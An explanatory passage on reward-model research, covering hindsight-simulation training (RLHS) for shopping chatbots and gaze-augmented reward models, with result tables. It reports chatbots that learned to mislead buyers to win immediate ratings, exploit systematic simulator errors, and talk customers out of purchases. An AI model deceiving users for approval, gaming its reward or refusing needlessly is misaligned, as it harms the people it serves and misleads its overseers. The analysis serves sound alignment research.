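The researchers trained the chatbots using a larger language model in place of people. This model simulated the customers and the outcomes, and generated the feedback. The simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training with immediate feedback, but their true utility fell below zero. Both rose when the feedback was given with hindsight.

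The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios, with half using each chatbot. Everyone rated the chat from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chat again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Result with real people | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
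|---|---:|---:|
| Rating straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people liked the two chatbots about equally, although one led most of its buyers to regret their purchase. More of these immediate ratings would not have revealed the difference. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

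This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, at least for a simple purchase, but it is less direct evidence about training on human labels because a language model gave the feedback during training. The researchers also set the participants' shopping requirements, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance. Effects outside shopping varied in size. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the starting model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the version trained on hindsight feedback 0.667.

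### If the simulation is wrong

*RLHS* argues that the method still works when the simulator makes mistakes, even if the simulator is the chatbot's own model. The simulator doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot can't persuade it to predict a better outcome.

For random mistakes, this is convincing. Suppose the simulator reports the wrong outcome for television A with probability $e$, so that the false claim sometimes appears to lead to a perfect purchase. The average simulated value of the false claim is then

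$$(1-e)\times(-1) + e \times 1 = 2e - 1$$

If the simulator is wrong 20% of the time, the false claim averages −0.6, still below the 0 for honesty. It would do better than honesty on average only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time.

Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem. Because the simulation leaves out the conversation, the chatbot can't manipulate the forecast for a given television, but it can change which television the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly treats every television from one brand as having 8K, the chatbot earns a high reward by recommending that brand and will learn to do so.

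Such errors should be rare in the shopping task, where a television either has 8K or doesn't. It would be much harder to simulate how a friendship will look a year after someone follows advice about a quarrel. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

Hindsight can also leave out what would have happened otherwise. In the study with real people, participants who bought nothing got no further information. If a chatbot wrongly told a customer that no television was suitable, the customer would leave without finding out. Training on such partial hindsight could make a chatbot too cautious, much as the filtered booking assistant in the experiments with simulated users learned to talk people out of booking. The researchers also tested giving the rater all the hindsight information, which should expose this mistake, but users of a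 real product rarely learn that much.

### Reward models with predicted gaze

Sophie's players could see where the robot was looking. Research on gaze and reward models does the reverse, giving the reward model an estimate of where a reader looks in the hope that this will help it infer what a choice was based on.

Preference datasets rarely include eye-tracking data, so Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, predicted it. They used models that other researchers had trained on eye-tracking recordings of people reading to estimate how long people will look at each word of a text. The reward model received these estimates along with the words.

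The training data were 6,567 pairs of answers from OASST1, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, and 5,938 pairs from HelpSteer2, where people had rated answers for helpfulness. The tests used 416 pairs from OASST1 and 364 from HelpSteer2. Among the best results for different models and settings, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.2% on OASST1 and from 53.3% to 62.4% on HelpSteer2.

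Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, changed how the estimates enter the reward model. People take in some of the text around the word they are looking at, mostly to the right when they read English. Lee and colleagues therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, with weights

$$k(d) = e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

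where $d$ is the distance in tokens and σ can differ between left and right. Training chose both values. On OASST1 they averaged 0.80 for the left and 3.47 for the right, so the token just before the one in view got 46% as much weight as that token, and the token just after it got 96%.

The two papers overlap enough for a rough comparison using the same base model, Llama 3 8B, and the same way of adding predicted reading times:

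| Accuracy in predicting preferences | Text only | Gaze on single words | Gaze spread over neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OASST1 | 65.5% | 69.3% | 74.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 53.3% | 59.1% | 62.6% |
| UltraFeedback | not tested | 65.7% | 74.2% |

The first two columns for OASST1 and HelpSteer2 come from Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, and the rest from Lee and colleagues. Lee and colleagues reran the earlier method and got nearly the same accuracy, 69.2% on OASST1 and 59.5% on HelpSteer2. Their datasets had 8,161, 7,592 and 63,966 examples before they removed a few per cent for length.

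These gains are promising but come from fairly weak reward models. An accuracy of 53.3% is barely better than guessing, and with only 364 test pairs, random sampling could easily shift a result by two or three points. The earlier gaze method's results also varied a lot between training runs on OASST1, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Spreading the gaze reduced this to 1.3, so part of the benefit may come from steadier training.

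The gains also seem unlikely to come from knowing how people read. Spreading the gaze equally to both sides did almost as well as the learned spread on OASST1, at 74.2%. On HelpSteer2 the learned spread was wider on the left, the opposite of the pattern in people reading English. The largest gain was on UltraFeedback, where an AI had supplied the ratings, so no human rater's gaze could have influenced the labels.

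A simpler explanation is that predicted reading times mark long, rare or otherwise informative words, which helps a reward model that has little training data. The predictor uses only text that the reward model already has, so it adds no information about the rater. Its predictions would be the same even if a tired rater had skipped the second half of an answer. A useful control would replace the predicted reading times with word length or rarity and measure how much of the gain remained.

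### What raters noticed and what they should have noticed

Recording the real raters' eye movements would provide the missing evidence of what they noticed. It wouldn't by itself make the reward a better target, because the trainer wants a reward based on what the raters should have noticed.

In the version of the import job where three quarters of raters go by the closing message, 70% of raters choose attempt A, which drops records. An eye-tracking recording would show most of them reading the message and ignoring the log. A reward model that gave the message more weight as a result would predict A and match raters' choices 70% of the time, while one that correctly scored the real repair higher would match them only 30% of the time. Both gaze papers measure success by how accurately the model predicts raters' choices, so on such pairs their test would favour the worse reward model.

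Better predictions of raters' choices are still useful where raters judge well. Galliamov and colleagues (2025, cited by Lee and colleagues) reported that gaze features made RLHF more efficient without reducing performance. But if the same hurried raters score the resulting model, their scores can't show whether it is better by the standard the trainer intended.

Recorded gaze might be more useful as a check on labels. If a rater never looked at the log, a developer could ask for a second look or give that label less weight. Response times alone would not justify either step, since a quick choice may just mean the comparison was easy. The developer would still need to know that the log mattered, and gaze can't show whether a rater who looked at the log understood it.
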